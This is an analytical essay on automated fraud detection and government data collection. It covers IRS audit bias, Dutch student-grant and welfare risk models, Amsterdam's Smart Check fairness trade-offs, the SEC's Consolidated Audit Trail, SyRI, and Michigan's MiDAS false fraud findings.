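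In 2024 the IRS also introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database for choosing whom to audit, and it planned two trials of machine learning. One tests a model that could replace the program's existing rules and filters for finding people who don't qualify for credits. Its target seems similar to the old one, so the simulations suggest it may not narrow the gap much, even if it makes fewer mistakes. The other trial, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses among people who claim refundable credits. It follows up on the suggestion by Elzayn and colleagues that the IRS could do more of this work cheaply by post.

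The agency has also tried to repair its data. It worked with the Social Security Administration and filled in many missing parental records, mostly for mothers. Records are still often missing for fathers, and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

The GAO found in 2024 that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The GAO also warned that because the IRS plans new audits partly from old results, it may select people who don't answer letters rather than people who break the rules. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and that failing to reply doesn't show a claim was wrong. A statistical model trained on such audits could repeat Robodebt's mistake of treating silence as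 evidence against the person.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from the new models and no target for reducing the gap. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Results from the credit-eligibility trial were due around 2026, but the IRS doesn't appear to have published any from either trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratio among claimants has improved. Political support for measuring it has also weakened, since the Trump administration has dropped equity and fairness from federal technology policy.

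### A Dutch score made from age, schooling and distance

The IRS's program draws on many records, but a Dutch agency produced a similar result using three facts about each student and no machine learning.

The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and some students falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and those registered near their parents higher than those registered farther away. Staff used the risk category to help decide whom to investigate. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students of non-European origin and announced €61 million in compensation.

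DUO didn't hold data on students' origins, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used totals from the national statistics office, which has records of where people and their parents were born. For every combination of schooling, age and distance, the office reported the number of students of each origin, rounded to the nearest ten. These totals were enough to show the disparity without revealing anything about individuals.

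Many auditors can't get such totals. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the problem could have been found without them, in an audit covering more than 250,000 students. The software starts with all the students in one group and splits it in two according to their characteristics. It then repeatedly splits the group whose members' scores vary most, until the groups would become too small. The researchers built the groups from 80% of the students and used the other 20% to check that the differences between groups weren't due to chance.

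For 2014 the software produced three groups. The researchers added the last column afterwards, using the official totals.

| Group | Students | Scored as high risk | Estimated non-European origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

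The group with the most high scores was thus the one with the most students of non-European origin. The software was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored highly, because it sorted students by the same three characteristics DUO had used to calculate the score. Anyone could have seen this from DUO's rules. The link to origin came from the official totals, and without them an auditor would have had to guess it. The method should be more useful for a complicated model, where nobody can see from the rules who gets high scores.

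It also can't show whether the scores were wrong. DUO knew the outcome only for the 3,179 students it had reviewed by hand, so the researchers compared how often groups got a high score rather than how often they were falsely suspected. Even proof of unequal scores wouldn't settle the legal question, because European law permits a rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues seem right to present their tool as a starting point for human experts.

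### The childcare benefits model

Unlike in these cases, the model in the best-known Dutch scandal did use a fact about origin. The tax authority used it to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

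Deleting the citizenship indicator would have been an obvious improvement. The student grant case shows why it might not have been enough.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for welfare applications, in 2019, the year the childcare scandal broke. City officials were determined not to repeat the scandal. Caseworkers read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

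Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes because these can reveal ethnic background. They chose a model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one official would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

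The city sought advice from the consultancy Deloitte and two data protection bodies, which approved the model. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates rejected it as disproportionate, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check's training data were a weak point. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. The judgements were also partly subjective, so the model could have learned any prejudices the caseworkers had.

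Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results of a first test, in which experts reviewed applications without consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looks fair depends on the measure of fairness used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
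| Share of sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The figures imply that the experts considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When these rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can treat the groups equally on every measure.

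A hypothetical model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 400 faulty applications in the first group and 600 in the second. In each group, it catches three quarters of the faulty applications, and a quarter of its flags are wrong. In the first group it catches 300 and wrongly flags 100 of the 600 people who did nothing wrong, or 17%. In the second it catches 450 and wrongly flags 150 of 400, or 38%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet an honest person in the second group is more than twice as likely to get one. The city could reduce that difference by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone in the second group, but it would then catch fewer of the faulty applications there, and flags would no longer be equally reliable in the two groups.

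Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear it equally. By this measure, the first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this, the data scientists retrained the model, giving less weight to past faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to their sound ones, and doing the reverse for Western nationalities. This weakened any link the model had learned between faulty applications and characteristics that tend to go with a non-Western nationality.

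The correction worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the city's tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than its caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table widened, and parents, whom the city hadn't checked, fared worse than before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic could leave or create unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women.

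### What happened with real applicants

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding faulty applications. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

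The model probably flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were bad, which led it to overestimate how common bad cases were elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this by requiring a higher score before flagging anyone. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as well, but the correction may have gone too far for applicants who differed from those in the training data.

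Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 women and 66 of 800 men. The rate for women would be 21% higher, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a fifth of the time. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence if the model had wrongly flagged many more people. The small numbers are also a reason for caution about the correction's apparent success.

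The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending at least €500,000. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible, said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists as an advantage that it judges applications better than staff do.

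Amsterdam's failure shows that a correction can pass its tests and still fail on the next group of applicants. It doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible, since this one had unrepresentative training data and a badly chosen threshold. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. An office that uses such a model would therefore have to measure its effects on each group for as long as the model is in use, which would require data on sex and origin.

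### Whether caseworkers are any fairer

When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased too and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told reporters that by ending the pilot, the city chose to return to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has repeatedly postponed it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the welfare recipients' council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this, but she did not see it as an argument for the model.

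The Dutch labour inspectorate reported in 2026 that caseworkers across the country vary in how they use their discretion over welfare applications. These differences don't necessarily follow ethnic lines, but little in the system would reveal it if they did. When members of parliament asked about the report, the minister responsible, Aartsen (2026), replied that supervising individual municipalities is a job for their councils, not his ministry.

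In Amsterdam's first test, the defenders were partly right that people may be no fairer than software. But the pilot didn't show that the model was better than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made it impossible to compare the fairness of the model and the caseworkers on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, which Lighthouse reporters helped to write, a person also reviewed each application. If so, the city could have made the comparison, but neither account reports one.

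A proper comparison would have the model and the caseworkers independently screen the same new applications. Each would flag the same number, so that neither could look better by flagging more or fewer people. Investigators would then examine every flagged application and a random sample of the rest, without knowing who had flagged what. The city would record sex, nationality and parenthood separately, for the analysis only. It could then count the faulty applications each side found and the honest people each side flagged in each group.

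The city would have to choose its measure of fairness before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one favoured the side it preferred. It would also need more applicants than the pilot, which covered fewer than 1,600 in all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 13.7% and 17.7% in the first test, it would need about 1,300 people in each of the two groups, and more to show that the model's gap differed from the caseworkers'.

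## How far data collection grows

Fixing one problem with automated oversight often requires more data. Amsterdam, for example, needed data on applicants' sex and nationality to check whether its welfare model was fair, though the designers had deliberately kept that data out of the model. Critics fear that agencies will never decide they have enough. Defenders answer that budgets, courts and politics limit how much agencies can collect, even if the technology doesn't.

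### Why agencies keep wanting more

A small random sample is enough to measure how common rule-breaking is, but it catches few offenders. If the imaginary welfare agency checked 10,000 of its million claims at random, it would find only about 1% of the wrong ones. To catch the rest, it needs records on everyone, because it doesn't know in advance whose claims are wrong. An overseer can also detect some breaches only by comparing two records. In a wash trade, for example, the same person buys and sells. A regulator that kept a random tenth of all buy orders and a random tenth of all sell orders would have both orders for only 1% of wash trades.

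Mistakes create demand for more data. After gaps in HMRC's travel data made holidaymakers look like emigrants, the Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. The IRS filled gaps in its birth records with help from the Social Security Administration. Both changes should mean fewer honest people are wrongly flagged, so someone who complains about errors may end up with a more accurate system that holds more information about them.

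Another data source reduces false positives if the agency uses it to clear suspects, as a payroll record might, but increases them if the agency flags more claims because they conflict with it. Suppose each source wrongly conflicts with 1% of honest claims, independently of the others, and the agency flags every conflict. With one source it flags 9,800 of its 980,000 honest claimants, and with ten it flags about 93,700. An agency that counted its false positives would therefore have a reason to stop adding sources, while one that counted only the money it recovered might not notice the increase.

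Another risk is function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that first justified it. Data is expensive and politically difficult to collect but cheap to reuse. Each new use can look sensible by itself, and nobody has to defend the whole collection at once.

### A record of every order

The Consolidated Audit Trail, the US regulators' shared trading database, grew under the first of these pressures. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within minutes. The crash wiped out $1 trillion in market value, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025), and regulators had no single record of who had done what.

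They could ask brokers to fill in questionnaires, known as blue sheets, but these cover only completed trades. Exchanges kept their own records of orders, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining them as slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single record 20 days after the crash, so its staff had presumably already been working on the idea. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

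Suppose an investor tells her broker to sell 500 shares. The audit trail gets a record when the broker takes the order and sends it to an exchange, and when the exchange receives it. It gets more records if she lowers her price, when 200 shares sell, and when she cancels the other 300. Software run by a subsidiary of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, links these records into one history of the order. The system covers US-listed shares and options, and shares that trade off the exchanges. No other source shows regulators individual orders across all these markets, including the cancelled ones they need to investigate spoofing.

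The 2016 plan also required brokers to report who their customers were. The SEC has since removed that information in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Brokers need not report individuals' Social Security numbers, full dates of birth or account numbers |
| February 2025 | They need not report names, addresses or years of birth of individuals in the US |
| January 2026 | The SEC makes both changes permanent, extends them to foreigners and companies, and lets the exchanges delete the customer details they already hold |
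| March 2026 | The SEC allows the deletion of older trading data |

The last change concerned data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

A regulator can still identify the customer. The broker converts her tax number into a code, which the system uses to generate an ID. Because the same number always produces the same ID, a regulator can follow her trades across brokers without knowing her name. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* calls the ID "anonymized", but "pseudonymous" would be more accurate. A regulator who wants the name can ask the broker, and the electronic blue sheet still includes the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer.

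### Ten times the data at four times the price

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to collect 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 it collected 154 trillion. The excess came mostly from traders' computers sending far more messages, not from regulators asking for new kinds of information. The options markets produced about 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 243.8 billion on a typical day in March 2025. When a rule covers every order and nobody limits the number of orders, the amount of data collected can grow without limit.

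The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The cost per million records was lower than planned, at about $1.60 if volumes stayed at their 2024 level, compared with about $3.80 in the original estimate. Storage became cheaper, but the total cost still rose because the number of records grew faster than the price fell.

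The 2026 budget is about $156 million, well below the peak but still nearly three times the estimate. Some of the savings came from holding less personal data. FindKnowDo puts the projected savings from the January 2026 changes at up to $6 million a year in cloud hosting and $7 million in operating fees. The changes also included a spending cap that requires the SEC's approval for any new feature that would materially raise costs, with exceptions for security and for keeping existing features working.

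### One lawsuit about fees and another about privacy

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the audit trail, and a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 let them pass the trail's entire cost on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the SEC's approval was "arbitrary and capricious", a legal term meaning roughly that an agency didn't give good enough reasons for its decision. The SEC hadn't justified letting the exchanges pass on the whole cost, and it had relied on its economic analysis from 2016 although costs had multiplied since then.

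The court suspended its ruling for 60 days so that the SEC could respond. The court did not decide that the SEC was collecting too much. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and the association challenged the new order in the same court eight days later.

The privacy case has moved more slowly. Investors and a conservative think tank, represented by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, sued in Texas and called the audit trail a "dystopian surveillance scheme". In February 2026 the judge agreed to the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until mid-July. By the April concept release, there was no ruling on whether the government may keep such a record, but the SEC had already removed most of the personal details from it.

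### The government prepares to take over the database

The SEC used the concept release, a document for gathering public views before an agency proposes a rule, to ask whether regulators needed the audit trail. It asked whether other records would do, which features it could drop, and whether to replace the system entirely. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) had written to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, two months earlier about the system's scope, security and funding. FINRA (2026) argued for keeping a consolidated trail.

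In July the SEC's inspector general investigated a leak of case files, which gave the American Securities Association a new argument, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026). The leaked material didn't come from the audit trail, so it doesn't show that the trail is insecure, but it supports the simpler point that any data a regulator holds can leak.

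In August 2026, SEC Chair Atkins wrote that investors and firms wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for the Consolidated Audit Trail, and he told staff to draft a rule giving it that responsibility (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The SEC proposed the rule on 20 November 2026. Exchanges and brokers would report "substantially the same information" directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would pay (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are open until 25 January 2027, and Atkins expected in August that the transition would take until late 2027.

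The SEC has reduced what it collects about people but intends to keep nearly everything it collects about orders. The association's president, Chris Iacovella, had called the system a "honeypot of sensitive investor information", yet he welcomed the proposal, which makes sense if his members mainly disliked the bills and the personal data. Someone who objects to the state holding a record of everybody's trades has less reason to welcome it, because the record would move from a company owned by the exchanges to the government.

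The new funding could also weaken a limit on growth, because the firms that fought the audit trail hardest were the ones paying for it. Brenda Hamilton, a securities lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that many people thought some of the opposition might disappear if the SEC's ordinary budget covered the cost. Congress could still limit growth by refusing the money each year.

### What the Dutch court decided about SyRI

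The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to link files about people and look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a particular area. The law listed 17 categories of data they could combine, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, debts, benefits and whether a person had health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

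A separate organisation replaced people's names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a secret risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched and sent their files to the ministry for a second analysis. People who still looked suspicious went into a register for up to two years, and the government did not routinely tell them.

Civil rights groups and a trade union federation took the government to court. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020, applying Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if it acts under a law, has a legitimate aim, and goes no further than is "necessary in a democratic society". The court read the last condition as requiring a fair balance between the public benefit of a new technology and its intrusion on private life. It added that governments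 adopting such technology have a special responsibility to strike that balance.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that linking files could help, but it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators even to the judges, so they couldn't check the government's assurances about how the system worked. People in the files couldn't find out that the system had examined them or work out how to defend themselves. The government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods that it regarded as problem areas, so the system might have picked people out for being poor or having a migrant background, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The law also didn't require an independent body to decide beforehand whether each project's data was necessary.

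The court struck down the legislation behind SyRI but did not forbid risk scores or the linking of government files. It also left open whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under European data protection law. A government could try again with a published model, notice to the people affected and an independent check on each project. The state did not appeal, so no higher court considered the reasoning.

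The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not turned up any new fraud. If so, the government had linked 17 kinds of data without any benefit, perhaps because SyRI didn't work or because there was little fraud to find. Dutch politicians remained interested in linking data. A law on data-sharing partnerships, which opponents called "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025 and lets police, tax officials, municipalities and others pool information about organised and financial crime.

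### British bank checks and the power to extend them

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 limits the bank searches it permits but leaves a way around those limits. The searches cover three benefits: Universal Credit, Employment and Support Allowance, and Pension Credit. An independent reviewer must report on how the welfare department uses the power.

Ministers can add other benefits by regulation. Parliament can approve or reject such a regulation but not amend it, and it very rarely rejects one. The Act rules out adding the state pension, which protects the largest group of recipients, who are also the group politicians least want to upset.

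The measure's history gives its defenders some support, because it shows that public objection can restrict a power before it becomes law. The previous government's version, introduced in 2023, would also have covered the state pension. It lapsed when that government called an election, and the version that passed two years later was narrower. It is harder to predict what happens after a power becomes law. Once banks have built software to search for people on three benefits, adding a fourth will cost them little, and a minister who needs savings will have an estimate of how much the change would bring in.

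### Joining up American records

In the United States, recent growth has come more from combining data that agencies already hold than from collecting new data. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, partly to stop the government from compiling files on its citizens. Under the Act, an agency generally needs a person's consent to share their record. One exception is a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. How much the Act restricts sharing depends largely on what officials and judges consider compatible.

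President Trump's Executive Order 14243, issued in March 2025, directs agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" so they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies must also share and consolidate those records, and drop internal guidance that hinders this. The order also seeks "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. It applies only as far as the law allows, so it doesn't repeal the Privacy Act. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

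There is a good argument for some of this data collection. For years the Treasury sent payments to dead people because it lacked full access to the Social Security Administration's list of deaths. Congress granted it temporary access, and in January 2025 the Treasury reported that five months of checks had prevented or recovered $31 million in wrong payments. This data sharing had a single purpose, used little information and concerned dead people, who need less privacy than the living.

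The US government set up a system called SAVE in the 1980s so that benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security data and let officials upload long lists of people, including citizens born in the US. States began using it to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 possible non-citizens, about one in 6,600. Local officials soon found citizens among them. A tool that wrongly flagged only one citizen in 10,000 would produce about 1,800 false positives on a list that long.

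The IRS has shared records collected for tax enforcement for use in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration officers addresses from tax returns to help them find people. The officers asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. In November a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that this had broken the law on tax secrecy, and she halted the arrangement.

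For decades the IRS had encouraged people without legal status to file returns, and many did because they believed the agency would keep their details to itself. If they stop filing, the government will lose both the tax and the data. Function creep can therefore make a database less useful for its original purpose, which gives the agency that holds it a selfish reason to resist. This protection is weak because the agency that wants the data usually isn't the one that will bear the loss.

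### Whether the retreat proves that growth can be reversed

Defenders can point to the audit trail as evidence that data collection can shrink. The SEC stopped collecting names, allowed the deletion of old records and cut the audit trail's budget by more than a third within a year. Deletion is also harder to reverse than a promise, since a future chairman can require new reports but can't easily recover deleted records.

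This retreat is a good example, but several things made it unusually easy. It saved money, it suited a chairman who wanted to reduce regulation, and regulators could still get the names from brokers, so they lost more convenience than information. The retreat still has some value, because officials must now pick a person before requesting a name instead of browsing a central list, and a thief who broke into the audit trail would no longer find everyone's address.

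The audit trail's opponents were also rich and organised. The American Securities Association alone reported spending $160,000 on lobbying over two quarters of 2026 in filings that mentioned the audit trail, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Citadel could pay for a federal appeal, but benefit claimants in a Rotterdam suburb couldn't afford that kind of legal challenge. SyRI ended only because campaigners sued on behalf of people who mostly didn't know they were in the system.

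These cases suggest that growth in data collection can be reversed when the burden falls on someone with influence. Brokers received a bill for the audit trail. In welfare and immigration, most of the burden falls on the people in the files, who seldom have much say. Alston's view that legal limits on welfare data are largely illusory is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it describes welfare and immigration better than the audit trail example does.

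### How to find out whether less data would do

Agencies usually defend a source of data by describing a case it helped to solve, but they might have solved the case without it. A better test would be to remove one kind of data at a time from a few hundred closed investigations and have staff who don't know the outcomes work through them again. If none of 300 past cases depended on records more than three years old, the SEC could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of similar cases would. That estimate may not hold for breaches that regulators never discovered, which might depend on different data.

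The SEC let brokers stop reporting the names of American investors in February 2025, so it could compare how long it took to identify suspicious traders before and after the change. It could also publish how often its staff had to ask brokers for a name, how long the answers took, and whether any inquiries failed as a result. If identification took two days longer and no inquiries failed, the central list of names was not worth its risk. The comparison would need some care because the SEC also lost many enforcement staff in the same period.

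For welfare, the useful measure is what the extra data adds to the existing results. The imaginary agency's present tool flags 67,000 claims, of which 18,000 are wrong. Suppose that adding bank data produced another 8,000 flags, and that investigators found 400 wrong claims among them. Only 5% of the additional flags would be right, and the agency would have searched a million people's accounts to find those 400 claims. Overall precision might still look acceptable, because it would fall only from 27% to about 25%. The agency could discover the low yield through a trial on a random tenth of claimants before it asked for everyone's data.

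People could still disagree about whether finding 400 wrong claims justifies a million searches. The answer might depend on whether the typical error was £50 or £5,000, and no number would be enough for Big Brother Watch. At present, they mostly argue without that number. The UK government published an estimate of the total its bank checks would save, but the estimate doesn't separate out the money the department could have found with the records it already had.

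## Whether people can contest an automated accusation

People accused by an agency usually know something that its records don't show. The café owner whose card terminal also took payments for her sister's bakery could clear up the mismatch in one phone call if the tax office told her what it was and someone there could act on her answer. Supporters of conditional automation count on such conversations to correct the software's mistakes. The law nearly always gives people a right to object, but whether that right works depends on practical details, such as where the agency sends its letter and what the official who reads the reply can change.

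### What a fair accusation requires

In American law, "due process" is the procedure a government must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property. British and Australian lawyers call much the same thing procedural fairness. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. The ruling also set out most of what a fair procedure involves.

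If the tax office thinks the café owner has hidden income, it has to give her notice, in time for her to respond and by a route likely to reach her. It has to give reasons specific enough for her to answer, such as £9,000 of card payments in March, because she can't rebut a letter that mentions only "irregularities". She needs a chance to respond with her own evidence, and someone who didn't bring the accusation should weigh it. The office should also have to prove its case. Tax law often makes taxpayers prove ordinary items such as expenses, but an office that alleges fraud normally has to prove it.

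Software can make an accusation hard to contest. A program can send notice to an online account that the accused person never opens. A learned risk score gives them no specific reason to rebut. If the same program flags a case and decides it, no neutral person has considered it. And a rule that treats silence as confirmation moves the burden of proof to the accused, as Robodebt did.

### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

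Full hearings are expensive, so courts have to decide how much procedure is enough. US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits. Officials sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him that his disability seemed to have ended, and let him reply in writing. He disagreed, and they stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

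- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The majority noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and thought doctors' reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision. He could still have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, although the wait for a decision was more than a year.

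The two sides disagreed about how often officials got such cases wrong. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed that far, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Neither figure was the true error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some of them never do. The court said the risk of error in the general run of cases is what matters, so the precision of a tool's flags is legally relevant.

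Judges don't apply the test as a calculation, but an example shows how much the value of a check depends on the error rate. Suppose the imaginary welfare agency sent a £1,000 bill to each of the 67,000 people its tool flags, 49,000 of them wrongly. A check that cost £50 per case and caught 60% of the wrong bills would cost £3.35 million and spare 29,400 people a total of £29.4 million in false debts. If only 2% of the flags were wrong, the same check would spare 804 people a total of about £0.8 million, roughly a quarter of what the check cost. An agency that has never measured its tool's precision can't know which case it is in.

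### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost about $47 million. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports. It might flag a claimant who said he had been laid off if his employer said he had quit. It also looked for undeclared earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter while the agency paid benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread each person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, much as Centrelink spread a year's pay over 26 fortnights.

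After flagging someone, MiDAS sent them multiple-choice questions, usually through an online benefits account. Many recipients had found work long before and no longer checked the account. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Another was why they had thought they were entitled to the money, and the ready-made answers included that they needed it. The questions didn't explain what had made the agency suspicious. If recipients didn't reply within ten days, or chose an answer that counted as an admission, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, which no official had to review.

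Fraud requires intent. A mismatch between two records is at best evidence that someone received too much money, and it gives almost no indication of whether she meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS inferred intent from a person's failure to respond, or from her answer to a question that an honest person could easily misread.

The penalties were among the harshest in the country. The agency could demand the benefits back, add a fine of four times that amount, and charge 12% interest a year. Suppose an electrician earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed $362 a week for the other seven. MiDAS would average her pay over all 13 weeks and treat her as having earned $600 in each, including the seven for which she had truthfully reported no earnings. If she missed the questions, she could owe $12,670 before interest, made up of $2,534 in benefits and $10,136 in fines.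 She would have 30 days to appeal, but many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the computer's findings, it concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud. A fuller review, described in Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), found that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made by itself were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some part. In total, there were about 44,000 false findings of fraud in under two years. Some of the people accused may still have received too much benefit by mistake, but the law doesn't fine people four times the amount for a mistake.

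### Nine years from launch to settlement

Unemployed workers and a union sued the agency in federal court in 2015. That year the agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings alone, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review the earlier findings. It refunded about $21 million. The refunds didn't compensate people for the bankruptcies, evictions and lost jobs that some of them blamed on the accusations, so two other cases continued.

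In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued agency officials and the companies that helped build the system, because states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court. The officials argued that they were immune too. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the due process claim against them go ahead, reasoning that any official should know that a state can't take people's benefits, wages and tax refunds without proper notice and a chance to be heard. The judges assumed that the claimants' account was true, as courts do at that stage, so the ruling clarified what the Constitution requires but didn't decide who would pay.

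The agency sent Grant Bauserman a letter in December 2014 saying he owed more than $19,000, and it took his tax refunds in June 2015. He protested, and that September he sued the state for damages. The agency dropped its finding within weeks, but then argued that he had sued too late, because Michigan gave people six months to file such claims and he had filed nine months after receiving the letter. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the state took his money. In 2022 it ruled, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October.

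Bauserman won because the agency had given him almost none of the procedure that Eldridge received before his payments stopped. But the courts took seven years to settle a claim that a competent official could probably have resolved in an hour. A right to sue afterwards may deter other agencies, but it does little for someone who needs their tax refund to pay the rent.

### What an official adds

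Michigan's two error rates give a rough idea of how much human involvement helps. Findings that staff had a part in were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, but 44% of them were still wrong. The comparison isn't exact, since staff may have handled different sorts of cases.

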